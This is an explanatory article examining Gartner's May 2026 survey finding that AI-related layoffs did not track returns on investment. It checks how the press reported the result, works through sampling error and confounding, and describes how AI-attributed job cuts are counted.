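# Do AI Layoffs Pay Off? The May 2026 Gartner Survey and How to Judge Its Claim

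## The Gartner survey and the news report of May 2026

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) reported in May that large companies with high returns from AI and automation had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative returns. About 80% of the organisations it surveyed had cut staff, and the cuts did not appear to produce a return on investment.

Return on investment (ROI) is the net gain from a spending decision divided by the amount spent. A company that spends $10 million on automation and gets $13 million in benefits has a net gain of $3 million and an ROI of 30%. With only $8 million in benefits, the ROI would be minus 20%. Many executives expect layoffs to raise ROI, because AI that does an employee's work should save the company that employee's pay. Gartner published its result while several of the largest technology companies were cutting thousands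 of jobs and spending record sums on AI.

### From the press release to Black Enterprise

Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, released the finding on 5 May 2026. The text of the press release is fairly careful, using the phrase "do not appear to translate" into ROI, but the headline states without hedging that AI layoffs "Do Not Deliver Returns". On the same day, Computerworld published *AI-led job cuts don't always mean stronger ROI* (2026), with comments from Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who spoke for the research.

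On 11 May, Fortune published *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), which combined an interview with Poitevin with other news about AI and jobs. Fortune later added figures to the article from a survey of nearly 4,000 workers in 25 countries by the workplace research firm Great Place to Work. In that survey, 82% of executives said that their company provided AI tools to help them do their jobs better, compared with 38% of employees without management duties. This separate survey has no bearing on Gartner's result.

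Black Enterprise, an American business magazine, covered the story later in the month. *AI Layoffs Surge Across Big Tech* (2026) credits Fortune for the finding on what high-return companies do, and Yahoo Finance for a quotation about freeing up budget. Its subheading suggests that companies may be overestimating AI's ability to replace people, which is the magazine's own inference. The article also applies the 80% figure to the wrong group of companies. Most of it is about Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

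Those companies don't illustrate Gartner's point well. In an interview with the trade publication CIO, published on 14 May as *AI-driven layoffs aren't making business sense* (2026), Poitevin said that layoffs at IT companies had mostly followed from shifts in strategy and spending towards AI as a product, and had less to do with AI taking over employees' work. Her advice was for companies outside that industry.

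### The layoff figures in the Black Enterprise article

Black Enterprise reported that over 92,000 technology workers had lost their jobs in 2026, over 45,000 of them in April. Both numbers come from Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts at technology companies. The first matches the site's count for the year so far, which Outlook Business (2026) gave as 92,272 in a report on the cuts that Meta and Microsoft had announced on 23 April.

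The second number, Layoffs.fyi's figure of 45,800, is for March. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, and eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026) both give that month. Oracle accounted for most of the total, with about 30,000 cuts worldwide. By early May, TelecomLive's *Tech Layoffs cross 92,000 in April* (2026) had wrongly dated the figure to April, and Black Enterprise may have copied the error from that article or a similar one.

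Layoffs.fyi's total for January to March was 81,747, according to an Investor's Business Daily article that a reader posted under the IEEE ComSoc summary. As a rough check, subtracting that from 92,272 leaves about 10,500 for the period from the start of April to the date of the later count, far below 45,000. eWeek mislabels the 92,272 as a first-quarter total. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate count of announced cuts in the United States. It recorded 33,361 at technology companies in April and 85,411 in the first four months of the year, according to HR Dive (2026).

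Spring 2026 was a bad season for technology workers, though not the worst on record. The Investor's Business Daily article reports 167,000 cuts in the first quarter of 2023. By August 2026, Layoffs.fyi had counted 127,180 workers laid off at 284 companies that year, according to TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026). That already exceeded the 122,606 counted in all of 2025. The site counts layoffs whatever their cause, so these totals don't measure only AI-attributed job cuts, meaning cuts that the employer says are due to AI.

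eWeek reported that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $674 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than double their spending two years earlier. Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and its chief people officer told employees that the cuts would help offset the company's other investments. Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 7% of its American workforce. The payments company Block cut roughly 40% of its staff, more than 4,000 people, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools and smaller teams had made a new way of working possible.

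### What Gartner means by autonomous business

The survey was about autonomous business, Gartner's term for companies that let AI agents and other automation run part of their operations. This is a broader subject than chatbots or layoffs. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps. To handle a refund request, for example, an agent might look up the order, check it against the company's rules, issue the payment and write to the customer. A system that only drafts the letter leaves the other steps to an employee.

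Besides agents, Gartner's list includes robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps, such as copying data between forms), digital twins (software models of a physical object or process) and tokenized assets (property whose ownership is recorded on a digital ledger). Some of this technology is much older than the current generation of AI. Gartner expects the growth to come from agents, and forecasts that spending on agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027.

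Executives disagree about how much these systems will decide on their own. In a separate Gartner survey that Angelo cites, about a third of chief executives and other business leaders expected autonomous AI only to help people make decisions, while another 27% expected it to make decisions with little or no human involvement.

Gartner recommends "people amplification", which means using AI to help existing staff produce more instead of replacing them. In the refund example, the same team would handle more requests or spend the time it saves on the difficult ones. By September, Gartner was also calling the idea "workforce amplification". In its announcement of new predictions that month, its analyst Tori Paulman described this as the opportunity executives had missed by treating automation as the goal (Gartner, 2026).

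### How Gartner ran the survey

Gartner surveyed 350 business executives around the world in the third quarter of 2025. To qualify, an organisation needed annual revenue of at least $1 billion or equivalent, and had to be piloting or have deployed at least one of AI agents, intelligent automation or autonomous technologies.

The survey excluded small and medium-sized firms, as well as large companies that had not yet started with automation. Among large companies that had started, the ones that qualified could differ widely. A manufacturer trying out a single agent in its accounts department would qualify, as would a bank that had automated much of its back office. The answers were at least seven months old when Gartner published them, which is a long time in a field where the products change every few months.

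### What Gartner published

About 80% of the organisations reported workforce reductions. Gartner found nearly equal rates of reduction among respondents that reported higher ROI from autonomous technologies and those that reported only modest gains or negative outcomes. The release does not give separate percentages for these groups or a cut-off between a higher return and a modest one.

The comparison bears on two beliefs. The first is that cutting staff produces returns, in which case companies that cut should appear more often among the high earners. The second is that companies whose AI works well need fewer people and can therefore cut more. Poitevin had the second in mind when she told CIO that one would expect the companies with the most ROI to be able to cut the most, "but that's not what we see". The near-equal rates are evidence against both beliefs in their simple form, although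 a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show what any particular layoff did to a company's results.

Most of the reductions seem to have been small. The CIO article gives the average as "between 1% and 15%", which looks more like a range of survey answers than an average. Computerworld reports cuts of up to 20% in some cases. Poitevin described the pattern to Angelo as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts", and took it as a sign that companies were experimenting cautiously. Few of these companies, then, had made cuts as large as Block's.

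### Budget room and return

Poitevin explained the result in the Gartner release: "Workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return." If a company cuts ten people from a department of 100, its budget room is the ten salaries it can now spend on something else, perhaps on the AI software itself. Whether the company comes out ahead depends on what the remaining 90 people and the software produce, and on what the freed money buys.

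Taken literally, her sentence goes too far, because a lasting saving on payroll counts towards ROI by the ordinary definition. Her interviews support the more modest claim that other gains are larger. She told Computerworld that labour reduction is "not the best" measure of ROI, and pointed to revenue, growth and time to market. By her account, companies that look only at the workforce tend to be the laggards because they never pursue these other gains. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI won't cut jobs*, she acknowledged that a smaller headcount may help cash balances in the short term, but said the organisations that get the most from AI invest heavily in people.

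The interviews describe that investment more clearly than the release does. According to Poitevin, high-return companies trained employees to use AI and to build their own agents and automations. They created new jobs for existing staff, such as supervising agents and checking their work, and planned routes into other work for people whose roles AI would affect. They were also more likely to tie hiring and performance criteria to AI skills, though Gartner did not say how much more likely in either the release or these interviews.

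Executives have continued to look to payroll for money to fund AI. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on newer Gartner research into businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue. Of these, 54% planned to fund AI initiatives through cost-cutting and reductions in selling, general and administrative staff, the category that covers most office jobs outside production. A quarter had already drawn on savings from headcount or consultants, while 46% had used new budget.

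### Gartner's forecast for jobs

In the May release, Gartner also predicts that autonomous business will create more jobs than it eliminates by 2028 to 2029. Poitevin's reasons are that declining populations will leave employers short of workers, and that customers will still want a person when the stakes are high and trust matters.

This is a forecast that Gartner had published separately, six months before the survey results, in a client report of 3 November 2025, *AI Won't Cause a Jobs Apocalypse, but It Will Unleash Job Chaos* (Poitevin, Lovelock and colleagues, 2025). Poitevin presented the same outlook eight days later at a conference in Barcelona, where Gartner (2025) described a coming period of "jobs chaos" in which companies would have to redesign, split or merge over 32 million jobs each year.

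Computerworld reports that Gartner expects automation to take over about 6 million of the world's roughly 2 billion jobs between 2023 and 2029, or 0.3%. The 32 million jobs that change each year would be about 1.6%. Gartner expects new demand for labour to build up in 2027 and 2028 and outweigh the losses in 2029. This demand would come partly from existing occupations that AI makes more productive and partly from new ones, such as managing AI systems. In September 2026 Gartner also predicted that by 2029 companies will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because AI had replaced them, often at a significantly higher cost. The survey of 350 executives did not test any of these figures, since it asked about their companies in 2025.

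Gartner describes the survey more fully in a report for clients, *AI Layoffs Aren't Paying Off; People Amplification Is*. The only public sources are the press release and what Poitevin told journalists.

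## What the survey shows and what it leaves open

Gartner found that companies with high returns from automation had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low returns. Much of the coverage suggests a broader finding, and some articles misreported the result.

### Misreadings of the result

In Gartner's survey, 80% of all the companies had cut staff. Black Enterprise misreported this as nearly 80% of the companies that cut staff seeing no higher ROI than companies with modest or no cuts. Gartner has not published what share of the companies that cut staff had low returns. It grouped companies by their returns and looked at how many in each group had cut staff, whereas Black Enterprise described a comparison of companies grouped by the size of their cuts.

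In the trade column *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say*, Zepeda (2026) wrote that the companies that cut the most and those that cut the least had nearly identical returns, and that in several cases the companies that cut less did better. Neither comparison is in Gartner's release, which gives only the share of companies that cut at all. The second claim would be true of almost any group of companies in which cuts and returns were unrelated, because some companies that cut less would still do better than some that cut more.

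Angelo reported in Fortune that Poitevin said the companies with high ROI were not the same ones that reported AI-related cuts. The near-equal rates in Angelo's next sentence rule this out, because if about 80% of the high-return companies cut staff, most of them were among the companies that made cuts.

Articles disagree, too, on why the companies cut staff. Gartner wrote in its release only that they "report workforce reductions". Computerworld's *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI* describes the lower headcount as a result of AI initiatives, while Angelo wrote that many companies had cut staff "irrespective of AI adoption". Other Gartner research from 2025 makes it unlikely that AI had taken over the work of most people who lost their jobs that year. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* attributes less than 1% of the layoffs announced in the first half of the year to AI productivity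 gains. That analysis covered more than 241,000 job events, according to Computer Weekly. Of these, 79% had nothing to do with AI, and 17% came from companies repositioning to sell AI products or services. The 80% and 1% figures are compatible because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of layoffs. A company that lays off 1,000 people, ten of them because of AI, still counts toward the 80%.

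The survey did not measure whether companies overestimate AI's ability to replace people, which is the subject of Black Enterprise's subheading. Gartner asked executives about staff cuts and returns, which do not show whether AI can do someone's job. An insurer could replace ten clerks with software that does their work equally well but costs as much as their salaries did, and the return would be zero. Another insurer might earn a high return from AI that replaces nobody but catches fraudulent claims the staff used to miss.

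### An example with 350 companies

Computerworld wrote that firms that cut staff because of AI were doing no better than firms that did not. This turns Gartner's comparison round, but fairly, as an example with invented numbers shows. (Gartner has not published the size of its groups.)

Suppose that, of 350 companies, 150 report higher ROI and 200 report modest or negative ROI. If 80% of each group cut staff, that makes 120 of the 150 and 160 of the 200, or 280 companies in total. Of those 280, 120 (43%) reported higher ROI. Of the 70 that did not cut staff, 30 (also 43%) did. In this example, companies that cut staff were just as likely to report higher ROI as those that did not.

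The same numbers show what is wrong with the sentence in Black Enterprise. In this example, 57% of the companies that cut staff did not get higher ROI, and the share was the same among those that kept their staff.

However, Gartner called the layoff rates "nearly" equal, and a small gap in those rates can mean a larger gap in the share with higher ROI between companies that cut staff and those that did not. Suppose that 123 of the higher-ROI companies (82%) and 157 of the others (78.5%) had cut staff, a gap of 3.5 points. Then 44% of the companies that cut staff would have higher ROI, compared with 39% of those that did not, a gap of just over 5 points.

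### Sampling error

A survey of 350 companies can miss a real difference by chance. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in a gap between two percentages starts with its standard error:

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the overall percentage, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of companies in the two groups. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If Gartner repeated the survey many times with new random samples, the measured gap would fall within this margin of the true gap about 95% of the time.

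For the layoff rates in the example, p is 0.80 and the groups contain 150 and 200 companies. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the margin is about 8.5 points either way. With only 70 companies in the higher-ROI group, the margin would be 10.5 points.

For the share with higher ROI, p is 0.43 and the groups contain 280 and 70 companies, so the standard error rises to 6.6 points and the margin to about 13 points. The margin is wider partly because so few companies kept their staff, and partly because a percentage near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 80%. A result of exactly 43% in both groups would be equally consistent with staff cuts being associated with a 13-point higher or a 13-point lower chance of higher ROI.

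Many executives would care about an effect smaller than that. If 45% of all large companies that cut staff got higher returns, compared with 35% of those that did not, a survey of this size would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in three. Gartner would need about 1,200 companies, with the same share cutting staff, to find it four times in five.

A very large difference in returns between companies that cut staff and those that didn't would probably have shown up in the survey. If half of the companies that cut had earned higher returns and hardly any of the others had, the layoff rates in Gartner's two groups could not have been so close. The survey is therefore decent evidence against the belief that staff cuts are what separates the companies that do well with AI from those that don't. It is equally weak evidence against a moderate benefit and against moderate harm.

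These margins also assume a random sample. In its release, Gartner gives the conditions companies had to meet but does not explain how it found its respondents or how many declined. If executives with a success to report were more willing to answer, a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias.

### Executives rating their own returns

The survey relied on executives to report their companies' ROI from autonomous technologies, and two executives can describe the same result differently. For example, two banks might each spend $10 million on AI agents and save $4 million in salaries. One executive might count the savings as a return on the agents, while the other books them under a restructuring programme and reports a modest return. If most respondents counted payroll savings, the ROI ratings favoured companies that cut jobs, which makes the lack of a gap between them and other companies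 more striking. If most left those savings out, the ratings omitted the main financial benefit of a layoff. Gartner acknowledged in its September predictions that workforce cuts may bring short-term financial gains, but argued that they deplete the supply of future talent.

Executives may also be too hopeful. In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) described research he and his colleagues had done on how managers talk about AI. In about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, where companies present their results to investors, the managers' tone was consistently optimistic but had no significant relationship to productivity. This is only indirect evidence about Gartner's respondents, because executives have more reason to sound confident on an earnings call than in a survey.

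Even honest mistakes would make a real effect harder to see. Suppose companies that cut staff are 20 points more likely to have higher ROI, but one executive in five puts their company in the wrong group. The measured gap would shrink to 12 points, which is within the 13-point margin.

### Small cuts and small pilots

The published comparison divides companies into those that cut staff and those that did not. A company with 10,000 employees that let 100 go counts the same as one that let 1,500 go. If high-return companies had typically cut 12% of their staff and low-return companies 2%, the share of companies making cuts could still have been 80% in both groups.

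Gartner seems to have some data on the size of the cuts. In *40% of services will be AI-augmented by 2028*, Tse (2026) quotes the client report on the survey, which links different kinds of automation to different workforce reductions: 14% for augmented management and autonomous operations, 15% for products that adapt themselves or for machine customers (software that buys things on its own), and 20% for what Gartner calls a programmable economy, in which software carries out transactions automatically. The 20% figure may be the source of Computerworld's statement that some companies had cut by up to a fifth. Tse's article does not break these figures down by ROI, so they cannot show whether companies with deeper cuts did better or worse. Poitevin's comment in *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense* that the companies with the most ROI did not cut the most suggests that Gartner made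 this comparison, but the numbers are not public.

Mixing pilots with full deployments causes a similar problem. A bank might try out an agent in a team of 20 while closing branches and laying off 500 people. It would meet Gartner's conditions and count as a company that cut staff, but we could learn little about the agent from the layoffs or the bank's overall results.

Limited use of this kind was common at the time. In another survey, of 469 chief executives and other senior executives, which ended in the last quarter of 2025, 54% of the chief executives said their automation was limited to specific tasks (Gartner, 2026). In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three quarters said they were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting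 or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

Layoffs based on AI had little chance of paying off in companies where AI did little. If a minority of companies used AI across whole departments and gained from layoffs, an average over all 350 could hide those gains.

### Weak companies may cut more

A company's health affects both whether it cuts staff and what return it gets on AI, a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, a retailer with falling sales may lay off a tenth of its employees and install AI in the same year. If its return on the AI is poor, the falling sales may be the cause, and the layoffs may even have helped.

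Goldman Sachs analysts found signs of this among companies that had recently announced layoffs. These companies' profits had grown more slowly that year than those of comparable companies in the same industries, while their debt, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster (Fortune, 2025).

The 350 invented companies can show how confounding hides a benefit. This time, 130 are in good financial health and 220 are struggling. The table gives the number of companies with higher ROI in each group.

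| | Cut staff | Did not cut staff |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy companies | 63 of 90 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Struggling companies | 57 of 190 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All companies | 120 of 280 (43%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |

Among both healthy and struggling companies, those that cut jobs were 10 percentage points more likely to have higher ROI. The benefit disappears in the bottom row because struggling companies cut more often (86% of them, against 69% of healthy ones) and rarely had higher ROI whether or not they cut. The published totals would be the same as before.

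Confounding can also hide harm from layoffs. If well-run companies were quicker to adopt AI and reorganise around it, they might cut jobs more often and still report good returns, even if the cuts had reduced those returns. Comparing companies of similar size, industry and profitability would reduce the problem, but Gartner's release mentions no such adjustment.

### When the returns arrive

Gartner's respondents answered in the third quarter of 2025, when some of their cuts may have been too recent to judge. An insurer that lays off 100 claims handlers in July and gives each six months' pay has saved nothing by September. Over the following year it may save a good deal, but it may also find that the remaining staff cannot handle complicated claims. An early survey would miss both the savings and the damage.

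AI projects can take time to pay off too. Gartner (2025) reported that 72% of 506 chief information officers and other technology leaders surveyed in May 2025 said their organisations were breaking even or losing money on AI. A survey taken a few months later would include many companies that were still paying for their systems, and it could not distinguish those that were about to profit from those that never would.

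Ma reports that some of the companies in his research began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital for it. Woollacott reports similar evidence from Gartner's newer research on AI budgets, in which only 4% of organisations were paying for AI out of savings from AI they already had, while a quarter were using savings from headcount or consultants. The size of a cut made to fund AI depends more on the budget than on how well the AI works, so there is little reason to expect size and performance to be correlated at the time of the cut.

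Finally, the survey predates the agents of 2026. A logistics company might have tried an agent for customs paperwork in August 2025, found too many errors and reported a negative return, though a newer agent could do the job well. Better agents could make layoffs more profitable, but they could just as easily increase what existing staff produce. We can't tell from the 2025 answers which effect would be larger.

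### The claim for people amplification

In the same release, Gartner argued that the organisations that improve ROI are those that "amplify" people by investing in skills, roles and operating models. This claim needs its own evidence, because showing that layoffs don't raise returns would not show that training does.

There is little public evidence for amplification. According to a sentence Tse quotes from the client report, higher-performing organisations "invest more aggressively in people-centric capabilities". The report's examples are knowledge of autonomous technology and changes to people's roles. Poitevin's interviews add more examples but no numbers. Readers can check the layoff result against two near-equal rates, but nothing published so far gives the share of high-return and low-return companies that did these things, the amount they spent or the margin of error.

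Even if the gap is real, it is a correlation from the same survey, with the same weaknesses. A company whose AI is earning money can afford to train people, so the returns may have come first. Well-managed companies may be better at both training and choosing software. Executives who are enthusiastic about AI may rate their companies highly on both investment in people and returns. Gartner treats the lack of a correlation for layoffs as a sign that they do not deliver returns, and the correlation for investment in people as a sign that it does, but a survey of this design cannot establish either claim.

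The result also does not show that companies got high returns by amplifying people *instead of* cutting jobs, since about 80% of the higher-ROI companies had cut staff. Suppose that 90 of the 150 higher-ROI companies in the example invested heavily in people. Only 30 of the 150 avoided cuts, so at least 60 of the 90 must have both invested in people and cut jobs. Training the staff who remain after a modest layoff might be the most common pattern among successful companies. That explanation fits the published figures at least as well as the one in the release.

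Gartner's other research gives a further reason for caution. *Forget Layoffs* reports that teams using AI saved the equivalent of five hours per person per week, but spent most of that time on tasks that added no value. It also found that AI raised productivity no more than other technologies did. Gartner uses these findings to argue against expecting AI to reduce headcount, but they are equally a problem for amplification, which produces a return only if employees use the saved time well. Redesigning roles and training people may be the right response, but the public figures from the survey of 350 do not test that.

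Gartner has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells guidance on the subject, and its release also promotes a series of conferences for executives. Zepeda, who drew a similar lesson from the survey, works for a consultancy that helps employers improve their workplaces. These interests are a reason to ask for the numbers before redesigning a company around the claim, but they don't make it false. Companies that sell AI as a substitute for labour have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Other studies may support amplification better than this survey does.

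### A study that could measure the effect of a cut

The effect of a cut is the difference between what a company earned after cutting staff and what it would have earned with the same AI and no cut. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers need a convincing way to estimate it.

The cleanest method would be an experiment. A company with 120 similar customer-service centres could give them all the same AI agent, then randomly assign 40 to cut their staff by 10%, 40 to keep their staff and carry on as before, and 40 to keep their staff and train them to supervise and improve the agent. Because the assignment is random, the groups' earlier performance should be about the same on average. Comparing the centres that cut staff with those that carried on as before would give the effect of the layoffs, and comparing the centres that trained staff with those same centres would give the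 effect of amplification.

The researchers would take costs and output from the company's accounts rather than from managers' ratings. They would include severance pay, rehiring, errors and lost customers. They would also follow the centres for at least two years and publish in advance how they planned to measure success. The result would apply to customer service at one company, so others would need to repeat the study elsewhere.

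Few employers would choose at random who loses a job, but one that had already decided to cut staff at every centre could make the cuts in stages and draw lots for the order. Researchers could then compare the change at centres that had made cuts with the change over the same period at centres that had not yet made them, a method called difference-in-differences. If the cost of handling a request fell from $10 to $8 at the centres with cuts and from $10 to $8.50 at the others, the layoffs would account for 50 cents of the saving. The other $1.50 would have come from the AI or from something else that affected all the centres. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the full $2 would appear to come from the layoffs.

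Similar arrangements sometimes arise without anyone designing them. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examines how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, affects jobs for technical workers. Companies that choose to adopt such a tool early differ from those that wait, so the study uses when each company's contract with GitHub came up for review. It estimates how that timing changed companies' use of Copilot, then looks for differences in employment between companies with earlier and later reviews. The employment data come from Revelio Labs, which tracks headcount, hiring and separations (all departures, whether by layoff, resignation or retirement).

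That study measures how AI adoption affects employment. To measure how job cuts affect returns, researchers would need something that changes the date of the cuts but is otherwise unrelated to the company's results. Union agreements that forbid layoffs until a fixed date might work. Researchers could compare companies whose agreements ran out in 2026 with companies still bound until 2028, provided that both groups had introduced similar AI and their returns had followed similar paths beforehand. The comparison would be imperfect because a new agreement may also change pay and working hours, and researchers would have to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the layoffs.

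## Finding out whether AI was the reason for a job cut

An employer that blames AI for a job cut may mean one of several things. Suppose a travel company lays off 20 booking agents, each paid $80,000 a year, and says AI is the reason. The layoff saves $1.6 million a year in pay. AI may already be making the bookings those 20 agents made, or the company may only expect it to do so later. The company may want the $1.6 million to spend on AI. Or it may have needed to cut costs anyway and found AI a convenient explanation. The announcement could be worded the same way in each case, but whether the cut pays off depends on which explanation is true.

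### AI already does the work

In the simplest case, booking software took over part of the agents' work before the layoff. The company's records would show when the software went into use, what share of bookings the software completed without an agent, and how many trips the company sold before and after the cut. If 80 agents and the software sell as many trips as 100 agents did, and the company has not brought in temporary staff or an outside call centre, AI has probably replaced the other 20 agents.

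Comparing costs then gives the payoff. If the software and the people who check its work cost $600,000 a year, the company saves $1 million, minus whatever it loses on botched bookings and customers who wanted to talk to a person.

Outsiders seldom see such records and usually have to rely on what executives say. According to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), an online list of layoffs linked to AI, the software company Salesforce cut about 4,000 customer service jobs after its chief executive said on a podcast that he needed fewer people. A statement that names an occupation gives outsiders much more to check, such as how long customers now wait for an answer, than a statement that AI is changing how the whole company works.

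### Anticipatory cuts

An anticipatory cut is made before AI can do the work. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced a plan to have 20% to 30% fewer people working in product supply by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The distant date and wide range suggest that much of the automation is still to come.

Whether such a cut pays off depends on whether the forecast behind it is correct. Suppose the travel company lays off its 20 agents now, expects the software to be ready at once, and pays for it only when it works. If the software arrives on time, the company gains $1 million in the first year, as before. If the software is a year late, the company has to hire temporary agents for $2 million and ends up $400,000 worse off than if it had kept its own staff. Severance of $15,000 per agent costs $300,000 in either case, leaving a gain or a loss of $700,000.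 With these numbers, the layoff makes sense in its first year only if the software is more likely than not to be ready on time.

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who write about how businesses use AI, think employers are too quick to cut jobs based on AI's potential. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* describes a global report in which they advise against layoffs and hiring freezes before AI has delivered value. They argue that acting ahead of what AI can do today creates risk rather than efficiency.

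The risk is smaller when the cut is slow. A company with four years to reach its target can rely partly on attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If the automation works less well than expected, that company can change its plan, while one that made all its layoffs in a single week would have to hire again.

### Cuts that pay for AI

A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI without using AI to do those jobs. In the *Challenger Report* (2026) for April, Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that technology companies were often citing their AI spending when they announced layoffs. He said the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. CBS News (2026) likewise reported that some technology companies say they are shifting spending from labour to AI.

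Meta fits this description well, since its chief people officer presented the spring layoffs to employees as a way to offset other investments. That explanation is about the budget, not what software can do. The evidence for Microsoft, which offered voluntary retirement, is weaker because it rests on timing alone. HR Dive names both companies as heavy investors in AI at a time of rising technology layoffs, but a company can shrink its workforce and buy computing equipment in the same year without using the savings to pay for the equipment.

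The savings from Meta's job cuts are small compared with planned capital spending. If we assume that each of the roughly 8,000 jobs Meta was cutting cost $400,000 a year, ending them would save $3.2 billion a year. Meta and three other technology companies planned to spend $674 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of about $168 billion each. Meta's saving would cover roughly 2% of that average.

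A good return on AI does not show that a layoff was a good idea, because it leaves out the value of the work that nobody does any more. Suppose the travel company spends the agents' $1.6 million on pricing software that raises its profit by $2 million before the software's cost. If the 20 agents had been bringing in $2.2 million a year before their pay, the company is $200,000 worse off after the exchange. If it had kept the agents and borrowed the money for the software, it would have earned the same return on the software and been $400,000 better off before interest.

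### AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that the company would have made anyway. It can tempt executives because "AI has made us more efficient" usually sounds better to investors than "sales are falling" or "we hired too many people."

Suppose the travel company's bookings have dropped by a fifth. Eighty agents can then handle all of them without any AI. The layoff still saves $1.6 million and may be sensible, but none of the saving is a return on AI. If a rival with steady bookings believed that AI had made the layoff possible and copied it, the rival would be short of staff.

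AI washing is more likely if the company had poor sales, lost a contract or hired fast for years, or if the departments that lost staff weren't using AI. None of these proves it, because a company with falling sales can also have software that works. Proof would require knowing what the company would have done without AI, which outsiders can't observe and executives may not know.

Companies can also have more than one reason for cutting jobs. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), which has the full-year figures, Andy Challenger attributed technology layoffs in 2025 to both the industry's fast move into AI and its over-hiring during the previous decade. In April 2026 he said that AI was the main reason chemical companies had given for their cuts that year, but that foreign competition was also a factor. A chemical company might automate a plant because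 cheaper imports are putting it under pressure. The resulting layoffs would be partly due to AI, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as AI washing or to attribute them entirely to AI.

### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts

Most news reports about the number of AI layoffs in the United States rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Every month the firm counts the job cuts employers have announced and sorts them by reason. It began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023.

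The firm records the reason the employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the firm's count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. Each of the four situations at the travel company could therefore add the same 20 jobs to the AI total.

The 28 reasons in the 2025 table add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374 job cuts, so the table counts each cut under only one reason, even if it had two. Any chemical industry layoffs filed under AI would be missing from the category for market and economic conditions, even if foreign competition had contributed to them.

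The count can also miss cuts in which AI played a part. An employer may describe a layoff as restructuring (133,611 cuts in 2025) or cost-cutting (81,392), or give no reason (21,918). The firm filed another 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". If all of those were due to AI, the 2025 AI total would rise from 54,836 to 75,055, or from 4.5% of all cuts to 6.2%. In April 2026 the firm filed 9,295 cuts under voluntary severance and buyouts. That category could include a retirement offer like Microsoft's, even if the company made the offer to free up money for AI.

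These figures also count announced job cuts rather than actual departures. CME Group (2026), which operates several financial exchanges, cautions that the report does not separate layoffs planned for the near future from those planned for later, or layoffs from attrition. The report also leaves out jobs that employers cut in small batches over a longer period.

### The figures for 2026

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May. It was 10% in February, according to Eastern Mirror's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). The *Challenger Report* (2026) for June put the share at 31%, and AI was the most common reason for the fourth month in a row.

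The rise did not continue. The figures for July and for August to October, and the approximate figures for the start of the year, are differences between consecutive published running totals.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
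| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI figures for November come from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (CFi.CN), which summarised Challenger's report in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They are consistent with Challenger's earlier count of 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to the end of 2025. Adding 142,393 to that count gives 214,218, the running total in the article.

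According to the same article, the November 2026 figure was more than 16 times October's, so at most about 1,300 of October's job cuts, or 3%, were attributed to AI. In December 2025, only 142 were. AI's abilities did not fall and recover this sharply, so the swings must come mostly from which large employers happened to announce layoffs and how they explained them. The jump from 7% to 40% in four months is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI was becoming able to do people's jobs.

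One employer may account for a large share of the job cuts attributed to AI in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the industry's highest total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state, with 15,790. Blumenfeld does not say how many jobs Procter & Gamble's plan covers or which reason the firm recorded for it. If the plan accounts for more than two thirds of the Ohio cuts and the firm recorded AI as the reason, it also makes up over half of the month's AI total, although the company has until 2030 to carry it out.

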